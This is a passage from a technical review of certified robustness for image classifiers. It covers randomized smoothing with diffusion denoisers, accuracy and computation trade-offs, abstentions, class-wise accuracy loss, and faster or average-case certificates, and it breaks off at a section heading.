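Bai and colleagues took more care over misleading gradients than the other two groups had. Setting g to 0 or 1 removes its gradient, so they attacked through a smooth substitute for the mixed classifier. They also ran an attack that uses no gradients, and it found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. When they left the transformation fully in place for the gradient attacks, the gradient-free attack found 12 examples that those attacks had missed, which suggests that the transformation had been hiding useful gradients.

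### What a counterexample proves

A certificate is false if any change to the input within its radius alters the answer. For randomized smoothing, the change must alter the smoothed classifier's answer, not just one noisy vote. The procedure allows one false certificate in a thousand, so a single one may be an allowed error, but many would reveal a mistake in the proof or the program.

A single counterexample can't refute a robust accuracy of 70%, because that figure already includes failures on 30% of the images. A better attack can only lower the figure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) draws the same distinction and proposes testing both kinds of defence by planting weaknesses during training.

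They make canaries by choosing training images that are probably close to the boundary between two classes and giving each the wrong one of the two labels. After training the defended model, they keep the canaries whose wrong label it has learned and search for a small change to each that makes the model predict the correct label. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images as canaries. The first three defences are forms of adversarial training, and CROWN-IBP is a certified defence that requires special training.

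| Defence | Success rate of ordinary attacks | Canaries restored to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| Randomized smoothing | 8.3% | 26.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.3% | 31.7% |

The three forms of adversarial training had robust accuracies within 3 points of one another but differed widely on the canaries. For the two certified defences, no successful change was inside a certified radius. The average certified radius under smoothing was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images, which reflected the planted weakness.

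The 91.1% figure may not hold for ordinary images, because Jung and Szyller chose the canaries to be fragile and the attack only has to move each picture back to the class it really shows. The audit requires retraining the model, so it cannot test a published classifier as it stands. Jung and Szyller leave purification defences to future work. For certified defences, the search can expose a false certificate, but finding none adds little to a valid proof.

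## How much accuracy is lost, and why

A defence can issue valid certificates and still misclassify more ordinary images than the classifier it protects. On ImageNet, the off-the-shelf combination used by Carlini and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 82.8%, while the same classifier without the defence reaches 88.6%. They described "much higher clean accuracy as an added bonus" of their method in comparison with other certified models. The specially trained models that had done best at radius 0.5 had clean accuracies of 66% and 68%.

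### Clean accuracy with and without the defence

| Dataset and classifier | Undefended | Defended, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, BEiT-large | 88.6% | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.9% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 95.2% | 83.8% | 65.8% | 33.2% |

Even the smallest loss on ImageNet, 5.8 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the share of images the ViT fails to classify correctly rises nearly sixfold at the lowest noise level, from 2.1% to 11.9%.

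The loss depends on the radius being certified. The headline ImageNet result at radius 0.5 uses σ = 0.25 and loses about 6 points of clean accuracy. The best results at radii 1.0 and 1.5 use σ = 0.5 and lose 11.5 points, and those at 2.0 and above lose nearly 29. Someone who expects attacks may still find this loss worthwhile, since an undefended classifier often has almost no accuracy against changes of length 0.5. But the loss from smoothing is large compared with that from PatchCleanser, which lowered the accuracy of an unchanged ImageNet classifier by only 1.2 points.

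### What the noise destroys

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. It completely hides some details of the picture, so a denoiser cannot reliably recover them.

The same noise degrades larger images less. Averaging a 224 by 224 ImageNet image over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels gives a 32 by 32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, and makes the noise seven times weaker, reducing σ from 1.0 to 0.14. This probably explains why the ImageNet classifier loses 29 points at σ = 1.0 while the CIFAR-10 ViT loses 48, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

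At σ = 0.25, the ViT was 11 points more accurate than the network that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise, but at σ = 1.0 it was barely ahead, at 49.5% to 47%. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 61.6% at σ = 1.0 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-110 that they had fine-tuned on denoised images. The noisy copies evidently contain more information than the unchanged ViT can use, so the information destroyed by the noise cannot explain all of the ViT's loss of accuracy.

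### The shift between denoised and natural images

An off-the-shelf classifier is trained on natural photographs, and denoised images look different from them. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe this as a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use. They measured it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with Euclidean distance and LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to people. By both measures, the denoised images were further from the originals when σ was higher. They were still closer to the originals than the noisy images were, which is why adding a denoiser helps.

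A classifier can learn to recognise images that denoising has only blurred, but training it on denoised images that contain hallucinated content may teach it incorrect associations.

Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy at lower noise levels. In a separate test by Carlini and colleagues, the ViT classified 84.9% of single denoised copies correctly at σ = 0.25 and 71.6% at σ = 0.5. Its clean accuracy after voting was 3 to 5 points higher, because the vote is still correct when only a minority of copies are misclassified. Voting did not help at σ = 1.0, where accuracy was 50.8% on single copies and 49.5% after voting.

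### Abstentions

The usual way to measure clean accuracy partly explains why voting stops helping. Researchers run the certification procedure and count an image as correct only if the right class provably has more than half the votes. Suppose a photo of a cat gets 45% of its votes for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 25% for "deer". Although "cat" is clearly ahead, the procedure abstains and the image counts as an error.

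When Súkeník and colleagues evaluated Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models, they counted abstentions separately from wrong answers. The accuracies they found are close to those Cohen and colleagues published for CIFAR-10.

| Noise level σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

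From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 34 points. Abstentions account for 25 of these and wrong answers for only 9.

Súkeník and colleagues suggest two partial remedies, neither of which requires training. The first is to estimate the runner-up class's share of the votes separately, instead of assuming that it receives every vote the leading class does not. In the example, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.30 give a certified radius of about 0.2σ, so the image would count as correct. The second is to draw more noisy copies, which helps when the leading class's true share is only slightly above one half.

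A deployed system compares the top two classes when it makes a prediction, so it would answer "cat". Published clean accuracies therefore understate how often such a system answers correctly, although it would also give some wrong answers on inputs where the certification procedure abstains. These abstention rates are for networks trained with noise, and may differ when a diffusion model is placed in front of the network.

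### Classes whose regions shrink

Smoothing also changes a classifier's decision regions, the sets of inputs it assigns to each class. The smoothed classifier assigns an input to a class only if enough noisy copies of that input fall in the base classifier's region for that class.

If the boundary between two classes is flat, smoothing leaves it in place, because noisy copies of any point on the boundary fall equally on both sides. If one class occupies a narrow wedge inside the other, most noisy copies of a point near the tip land outside the wedge, so the smoothed classifier assigns the tip to the surrounding class. A region enclosed on all sides can disappear.

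Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove several versions of this. If a class's region fits inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions, and there are c classes, the region vanishes once

σ > R · √(c/d).

The reason is that Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d. When this length is well above R, most noisy copies land outside the ball of radius R, even those of the point at its centre. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a ball of radius √d/2 contains every possible image. For two classes, the formula then limits σ to about 0.71, whatever the image size. The same limit applies to certificates with more classes, because the certification procedure treats all rival classes as one.

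Smoothed classifiers still work at σ = 1.0, so their regions cannot all be enclosed in this way. Noisy pixel values often fall outside 0 to 1, and a network has to classify those inputs too. A denoiser should enlarge the regions further, because every noisy image it turns into a recognisable cat is in the combined classifier's cat region.

Mohapatra and colleagues also measured accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class. They trained networks with noise and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table gives averages over several networks.

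| Noise level σ | Accuracy of the worst class | Accuracy of the best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |

In one example, the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats at σ = 0.12 but only 22% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it recognised 68% of ships.

A CIFAR-10 network trained without noise had an accuracy of at least 78% on every class before smoothing. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes, presumably because it gave nearly every noisy image the same label.

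The theorems concern idealised shapes such as balls and cones, and nobody in this work measured the shape of the region that a real network classifies as cats. Noise may lower accuracy on cats simply by hiding the details that distinguish them from dogs. The unequal accuracies are a problem under either explanation. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts people into categories, and argue that nobody should use smoothing for such a purpose until researchers have solved the problem.

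Training with noise enlarges the regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by using a larger number of noisy copies of each training image. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class rose from 46% with one copy to 52% with 25, but fell to 0% with 50. Lowering σ only for the most affected inputs is not a simple fix either, because the ordinary certificate requires the same noise level everywhere.

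All these networks classified noisy images directly. A good denoiser probably reduces the imbalance, but we can't tell by how much from the average accuracies that Carlini and colleagues report.

### Repairs that require training

If accuracy falls partly because the classifier is unfamiliar with denoised images, fine-tuning it on such images should help. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with both of their classifiers, of which only the ViT had been trained on extra data.

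| Classifier | Extra data | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | no | 83.8% | 65.8% | 55.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | no | yes | 85.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| ViT | yes | no | 88.1% | 77.0% | 63.0% |
| ViT | yes | yes | 91.2% | 81.5% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by about as much as switching to the ViT did. Switching improved clean accuracy more. The comparison does not isolate the value of extra data, because the ViT is also larger, has a different design, and was already 2.7 points better without any defence.

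Even the best row's accuracy is well below the undefended ViT's 97.9%. Fine-tuning recovered about a third of the ViT's lost accuracy at σ = 0.25 and about a fifth at σ = 0.5. Lost information, abstentions and imperfect fine-tuning presumably account for the rest of the loss.

Hedayatnia and colleagues compared this ordinary fine-tuning with their own search for misleading noise. The table shows clean accuracy.

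| Dataset and noise level | Unchanged classifier | Fine-tuned with random noise | Fine-tuned with the most misleading noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 78.4% | 79.0% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 62.0% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 38.6% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 59% | 67% | 68% |

Random noise alone brings most of the improvement. The differences between the last two columns are small given that the tests used only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, and neither column is consistently higher. The search for misleading noise seems to help more with certified accuracy at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 46.6% with the search and 42.8% with random noise.

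*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* addresses images that no longer show the object after denoising. The method makes several denoised copies of each training image and trains only on those that the current classifier labels correctly. It treats the rest as hallucinated, although a classifier can also mislabel a copy that is faithful but blurred. If the classifier labels every copy of an image correctly, the method also trains on versions altered to be harder to classify.

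This selection improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 28.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 32.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 54.4% to 48.1%. On ImageNet, the method updated only about 1% of the classifier's parameters and reached clean accuracy of 81.1%, 77.0% and 66.2% at the three noise levels. These figures are clearly better than the 2022 method's only at σ = 1.0, though the classifier is less than a third as large.

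Multi-scale smoothing, proposed by Jeong and Shin in 2023, combines several noise levels in one defence. It leaves the classifier unchanged but trains the denoiser, which has 552 million parameters on ImageNet. According to the comparison in the paper on confidence-aware fine-tuning, it certified 32.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 with a clean accuracy of 85.1%, while the 2022 method certified 32.1% with a clean accuracy of 77.0%. In the ImageNet comparison at radius 2.0, multi-scale smoothing, again with a smaller classifier, had higher clean accuracy than the 2022 method (69.0% against 60.0%) but lower certified accuracy (14.6% against 29.5%).

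All of these repairs require training. Fine-tuning 1% of a classifier takes little compute compared with training the original models, as does the fine-tuning that Carlini and colleagues tried. But fine-tuning requires labelled images and access to the classifier's parameters, which someone who uses a model through an online service may not have.

### Tasks other than classification

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested how denoising affects classification and three other uses of images. They used DINOv2, a network that turns an image into general-purpose features, and trained a small additional network for each task: classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to), estimating the distance of each point from the camera, and finding pictures of the same building. They then denoised clean images with the ImageNet diffusion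 model from the 2022 paper. The table gives the results for the largest version of DINOv2.

| Task and measure | Without denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Image search, mean average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

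The loss was largest for depth estimation, where the error rose by 57%. Belousov and colleagues report losses of 14–33% on the other tasks, but the largest loss in their results is 27% when measured relative to the scores on clean images. Larger versions of DINOv2 lost about as much as smaller ones.

With low noise, the images kept nearly all their usefulness but had little protection, and one attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% despite the denoising. The two noise settings are far apart, at timesteps 10 and 396 of the diffusion model, or σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on its standard schedule. The best certified results on ImageNet up to radius 1.5 came from levels between these, 0.25 and 0.5, so the test probably overstates the loss for someone who needs only a small radius.

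Belousov and colleagues appear to have denoised each image once, without a vote, so their results carry no certificate. Voting would probably have recovered a few points of classification accuracy. A depth map has no classes to vote on, and the smoothing theorem does not apply to it directly.

### Whether a robust classifier must be less accurate

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which robustness must reduce accuracy. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the class with probability 0.95. Many weak features, say 900, each have a mean of 0.1 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

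An attacker who may change every feature by 0.2 can turn a mean of 0.1 into −0.1. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier can resist by using only the strong feature, but it is then right only 95% of the time. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

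δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, this is 19%.

Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that in common image collections, including CIFAR-10, images from different classes lie several times further apart than the largest change that threat models usually allow. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in such a collection is perfectly accurate and robust on that collection. If images of different classes are more than 2r apart, a change shorter than r cannot bring an image closer to another class than to its own.

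The two results are compatible, because the classes overlap in the first case and are separate in the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost in practice comes from how people train networks. They show that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the collection, but the nearest-image rule would do poorly on new photographs.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* uses a more general condition, due to Pal and colleagues, that also covers new images. Suppose each class has a set of small volume that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier makes errors on at most δ + γ of images, even if an attacker can make any change up to length ε.

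The 2026 paper tries to create such well-separated classes by fine-tuning a published, pretrained image encoder related to CLIP so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. The classifier assigns each image to the cloud that best fits its features. It adds no noise to the image, so it avoids the losses that noise causes. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 90.1% and its reported certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 78.2%, compared with 88.1% and 63.0% for the 2022 method.

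The 78.2% is weaker evidence than a smoothing certificate. The radius depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its features can change as the image changes. The method estimates this constant from samples, and if the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. For features that are only approximately Gaussian, a theorem limits the resulting loss of certified accuracy to √(ε/2), where ε here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. A divergence of 0.02 could reduce certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 or more the theorem guarantees nothing. The main results also omit the accuracy of the same encoder without the defence, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by adding it.

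Smoothing requires classes to be well separated and to stay recognisable under the added noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, although the certificate covers only changes shorter than 1. Handwritten digits come close to meeting this requirement. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests on 500 digits, an unchanged classifier behind a diffusion model had a clean accuracy of 94.2% at σ = 0.25 and 93.8% at σ = 1.0, so quadrupling the noise lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Networks trained specially for smoothing reached 99% at σ = 0.25, about 5 points higher.

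Smoothing loses no clean accuracy only if the correct class provably wins more than half the votes on every image that the undefended classifier gets right. The noise must therefore leave enough information in most copies of the image, and the classifier must tolerate the denoiser's errors. A training-free defence has to achieve this with published models as they are. Bare majorities would preserve clean accuracy but give radii close to zero. Certifying a radius of σ requires about 84% of the votes to go to the correct class, and a radius of 2σ requires about 98%.

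## The computation needed for each certified answer

The method of Carlini and colleagues avoids the one-time computation of training, but it has to run a large diffusion model and a classifier thousands of times for each image it certifies.

### Two minutes or eight

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 graphics processor. A certificate with 100,000 copies therefore takes

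100,000 / 825 ≈ 121 seconds,

or about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes two weeks on one such processor.

For ImageNet, the 2022 paper reports "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32. At that rate, 10,000 noisy copies of an image would take more than four hours. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, they would take about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is almost certainly right, because *DiffSmooth* reports that the same diffusion model took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies on an RTX A6000, and that a ResNet-50 took another 11 seconds to classify them. The 2022 paper's classifier, BEiT-large, is slower than a ResNet-50, but not by enough to bring the total to four hours.

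In these timings, skipping the training makes certification about 50 times slower. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images needs no denoiser and takes about 11 seconds for its 10,000 votes, while an ordinary ResNet-50 behind the diffusion model takes 564 seconds. The slower method gains little in certified accuracy. In the *DiffSmooth* tests on 500 ImageNet images, the ordinary network with the denoiser certified 49.0% at radius 0.5 and 33.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 48.6% and 37.0% for the noise-trained network.

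Anyone using a noise-trained network has to train a separate version for each noise level and needs the training images to do so. The diffusion model takes less computation overall for a few certificates, but denoising for a thousand adds more than six days on one processor.

### Predictions without a certificate

A deployed system can answer with far fewer votes than certification requires. At the speeds above, classifying 100 noisy copies takes about 0.12 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 5 seconds on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues mention ten copies as an example, but that is slightly too few for an error probability of 0.001. A fair coin gives ten identical results with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.00195, so the system would abstain even if all ten votes agreed, and it needs at least eleven to answer.

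The smoothed classifier is equally robust whether or not anyone computes a certificate, but a user who gets only a quick prediction doesn't know whether that answer is protected, or against how large a change. Certified accuracy on a test set gives only the share of images whose answers would be protected. A user who needs a certificate for a specific image has to compute all the votes. If an attacker has already altered that image by less than the certified radius, the certificate also covers the original, which would have received the same answer.

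### Spending more to certify more

*DensePure* repeats the full reverse process 40 times for each noisy copy, and its designers acknowledge that it is very slow. According to *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, one CIFAR-10 certificate requires 4,000 runs of the diffusion network for each of 100,000 copies, or 4 × 10⁸ runs in total. At the speed measured for *DiffSmooth*, that would take about four days on one processor.

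The diffusion classifier proposed in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* uses computation differently, because the diffusion model itself classifies each noisy copy z.

1. Denoise z once without a class label to get an estimate x̂ of the clean image.
2. Add further noise to z, up to a higher noise level t, and denoise the result under the assumption that the image belongs to class y. Call the output x̂(t, y).
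3. Repeat this for every class and many noise levels, and give each class the score

score(y) = −Σ w_t · ‖x̂ − x̂(t, y)‖²,

where w_t is a fixed weight for each noise level. The class with the highest score gets the vote.

The score approximates a lower bound on the log-probability of the image given the class, the same kind of bound that diffusion models are trained to maximise. If all classes are equally common, applying Bayes' rule to these scores means choosing the class with the highest one. The researchers first tried to certify a diffusion classifier without smoothing, by proving a limit on how quickly its class probabilities can change. This method cannot certify any radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156, so they switched to smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

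The computation grows with the number of copies, noise levels and classes. The researchers report 10⁸ network runs per image for 100 noise levels and 10⁹ for 1,000, but their stated settings give a tenth as many. For 100 levels, 10,000 copies × 100 levels × 10 classes is 10⁷ runs. The table uses the lower counts. Its times are rough because they assume the speed from the *DiffSmooth* test, about 1,100 network runs a second, and the diffusion models differ.

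| CIFAR-10 method | Network runs per certificate | Approximate time | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 10⁵ | 90 seconds | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| *DensePure* | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 days | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier, 100 levels | 10⁷ | 2.5 hours | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Diffusion classifier, 1,000 levels | 10⁸ | 1 day | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

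The one-step figures come from a rerun and are somewhat below the 76.7%, 45.3% and 32.1% in the 2022 paper. Compared with those original figures, *DensePure* is no better at radius 0.25 and about 5 points better at the larger radii. The diffusion classifier uses less computation and does better at small radii, with a tenth of the usual number of votes. Its clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 91.2%, compared with 88.1% for the 2022 method.

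Two shortcuts reduce the computation the method needs. The first adds the same noise for every class, which makes the scores easier to compare because no class is scored on less favorable noise than another. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to maintain accuracy in a CIFAR-10 test. The second, used for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, quickly discards unlikely classes and spends the remaining computation on the rest. In a test on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 copies of each, the method certified 38.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 30.7% for one-step denoising and 29.3% for *DensePure*, both of which used small classifiers in this comparison.

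Both methods keep the original guarantee, because each vote depends only on one noisy copy and fresh random numbers.

### Local smoothing

Denoising takes most of the time, so *DiffSmooth* uses its extra computation on the classifier. It denoises each noisy copy once, adds a small amount of fresh noise to the result m times, averages the classifier's confidence over these m versions, and counts the top class as one vote. The smoothing theorem still applies because all of this happens inside the base classifier.

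With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising m from 1 to 21 increased the time per certificate only from 564 to 776 seconds. On CIFAR-10, where denoising is faster, the time rose from 97 to 240 seconds. A larger classifier would add more time.

The method still requires training, because the classifier must cope with the local noise. Noise-trained networks have been published for some designs, but the researchers had to fine-tune BEiT-large themselves, for 30 passes through the training data at each noise level. The table separates the effect of that training from the effect of local smoothing.

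| BEiT-large on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier, one-step denoising | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Noise-trained classifier, no denoiser | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| Noise-trained classifier, one-step denoising | 60.2% | 43.8% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| The same with local smoothing, 10,000 copies, m = 21 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
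| The same with local smoothing, 2,000 copies, m = 5 | 75.6% | 60.0% | 40.1% | 34.9% |

Putting the denoiser in front of a classifier trained on noisy images, without local smoothing, makes the results worse, presumably because the denoised images are blurred and contain no noise. Local smoothing gives the classifier inputs like those it was trained on.

The last row uses 10,000 classifier predictions, as the 2022 method does, but only a fifth as many runs of the diffusion model. With a ResNet-50, this would take about two minutes instead of nine. Certified accuracy is still higher than the 2022 method's at every radius shown. It drops steeply at radius 1.5 because the largest radius that 2,000 votes can certify is about 2.70σ. That is 1.35 at σ = 0.5, so certifying 1.5 requires the noisier setting σ = 1.0.

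### Fewer votes, smaller radii

The simplest saving is to draw fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis and colleagues estimate how much smaller. With n votes, the average certified radius is approximately

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

times what unlimited votes would give, where z is 3.29 for an error probability of 0.001. The formula assumes that the leading class gets at least 70% of the votes on almost all images. The table adds the ceiling for each number of votes.

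| Votes | Share of the full average radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 83% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 98% | 3.81σ |

By this estimate, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 cuts the computation by 99% and the average radius by about a sixth. In their tests on the vision-language model LLaVA, using 100 votes instead of 10,000 roughly halved the average radius, as the formula predicts, and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy.

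The loss is larger at some radii than on average. With 100 votes at σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is 0.375, so the headline ImageNet result, 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, would fall to zero. Raising σ to 0.5 would increase the largest certifiable radius to 0.75 but reduce clean accuracy.

The original guarantee still holds in full, because the confidence bound on the vote share is valid for any number of votes. Only the forecast of the average radius is approximate.

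Seferis and colleagues also save time by processing many copies at once. On four A100 GPUs, up to 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. They point out that a commercial service normally fills its batches with requests from different users, which leaves no spare capacity for the extra copies.

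Stopping early also reduces the computation. Voráček's method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold simultaneously for every number of votes. The procedure can therefore stop as soon as it has settled whether an image reaches the required radius, and its certificates are as sound as the ordinary ones. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues using noise-trained classifiers, this reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 hardly changed, going from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet.

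### Replacing the votes with a formula

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing goes further and replaces the noisy votes themselves. They run the classifier once on the unaltered image and compute how the classifier's internal features would respond to a very small change. Assuming that the features respond to noise in the same proportion, they derive an approximately Gaussian distribution for the class scores. The Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. They then draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often each class has the highest probability, and put the result into the usual formula for the radius.

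Drawing these samples takes almost no time compared with running a network. A certificate takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The original guarantee no longer holds, because the confidence bound accounts for chance in sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. A theorem in the paper limits only part of this difference, the error of the Laplace bridge. It applies only when the class scores vary little, and its limit contains a constant of unknown size. The theorem also does not cover the assumption of proportional response, which holds for small changes, whereas the noise on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28.

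On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Laplace-bridged smoothing reports a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5 for a classifier trained without noise. Certifying an image at that radius requires the correct class to get at least 84% of the noisy votes. When Lin and colleagues counted the actual votes of a classifier trained without noise, they could certify only 0.8% of images at the same radius. The formula therefore assigns about 80% of the test images large majorities that did not appear in the actual count.

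The smoothing theorem applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not certify the ordinary classifier, even though the ordinary one answers correctly on clean images. Attacks of length 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to almost zero. The 81.1% is therefore not a certified accuracy for either the smoothed or the ordinary classifier.

### Certificates that hold on average

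*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* openly gives up part of the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, approves an answer if the classifier is confident enough on a single noisy copy of the input. The confidence threshold is difficult to choose because false approvals must stay rare even under attack.

The defender collects a few hundred unlabelled images typical of those the system will receive and runs the ordinary certification procedure on each. The defender then picks the lowest threshold at which the quick test rarely approves images that failed certification, since only those can be falsely approved.

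How rarely depends on the attack. By the same Gaussian argument as in the smoothing theorem, a change of length r can raise an approval rate q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). To keep the rate under attack below α, the defender must therefore aim for

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% for r = 0.25, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The procedure also adds one imaginary false approval as a safety margin, so with 500 images the estimated rate is always at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. That rules out a radius of 0.75 with calibration sets of the size used, and the basic method has no results at that radius.

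The researchers tested ProxC on the 2022 combination of diffusion model and BEiT-large. Their version classified 59.4% of ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.5, compared with 77.1% for the original. The approved share in the table includes images for which the classifier's answer is stable but wrong.

| Radius | Approved by ordinary smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy among all images when approved, ProxC |
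|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 34.0% |

In the ResNet-50 tests, ProxC runs the network on 50 noisy copies of the input to choose an answer and once more to approve it, for a total of 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary certificate. The variant that needs the least computation takes both the answer and the approval from the same noisy copy, but its guarantee applies to that one random answer rather than to a majority vote.

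More preparation reduces the loss. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, ProxC approved 49.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 38.9% at radius 0.75. For 200 to 500 calibration images, this takes 4 to 10 million runs, or about two to five days on one A100 at the 2022 speed. The defender does this once and repeats it whenever the kind of images changes.

The remaining guarantee is that, on average, ProxC is expected to approve an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of future inputs. At radius 0.5, where it approves 37.5% of images, this limit would allow up to 13% of approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was 0.3% of all inputs, much lower than the 5% limit. An ordinary certificate limits the chance of error to 0.1% for each individual image. ProxC has no such limit for a single image or class, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit could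 concentrate on those it wrongly approves.

A defender can also use ProxC as a first check and run the ordinary procedure only on the images ProxC rejects. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, this needed 829 network runs per image instead of 2,000. It approved 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary certificate alone. The extra approvals are unproven, and the whole system still has only the average guarantee.

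## Choosing the noise level for each input: certificates that did not follow

Ordinary smoothing uses the same noise level σ for every image, although the best level differs between images. When an image is near the boundary between two classes, a large σ scatters its noisy copies across the boundary and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so a small σ is better. An image far from any boundary would keep nearly all its votes under much heavier noise, so a small σ only lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. Choosing σ separately for each image should therefore improve both accuracy and certified radius without changing the classifier. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 did this and reported clear gains, but their certificates did not follow from the smoothing theorem.

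### Tuning the noise to the image

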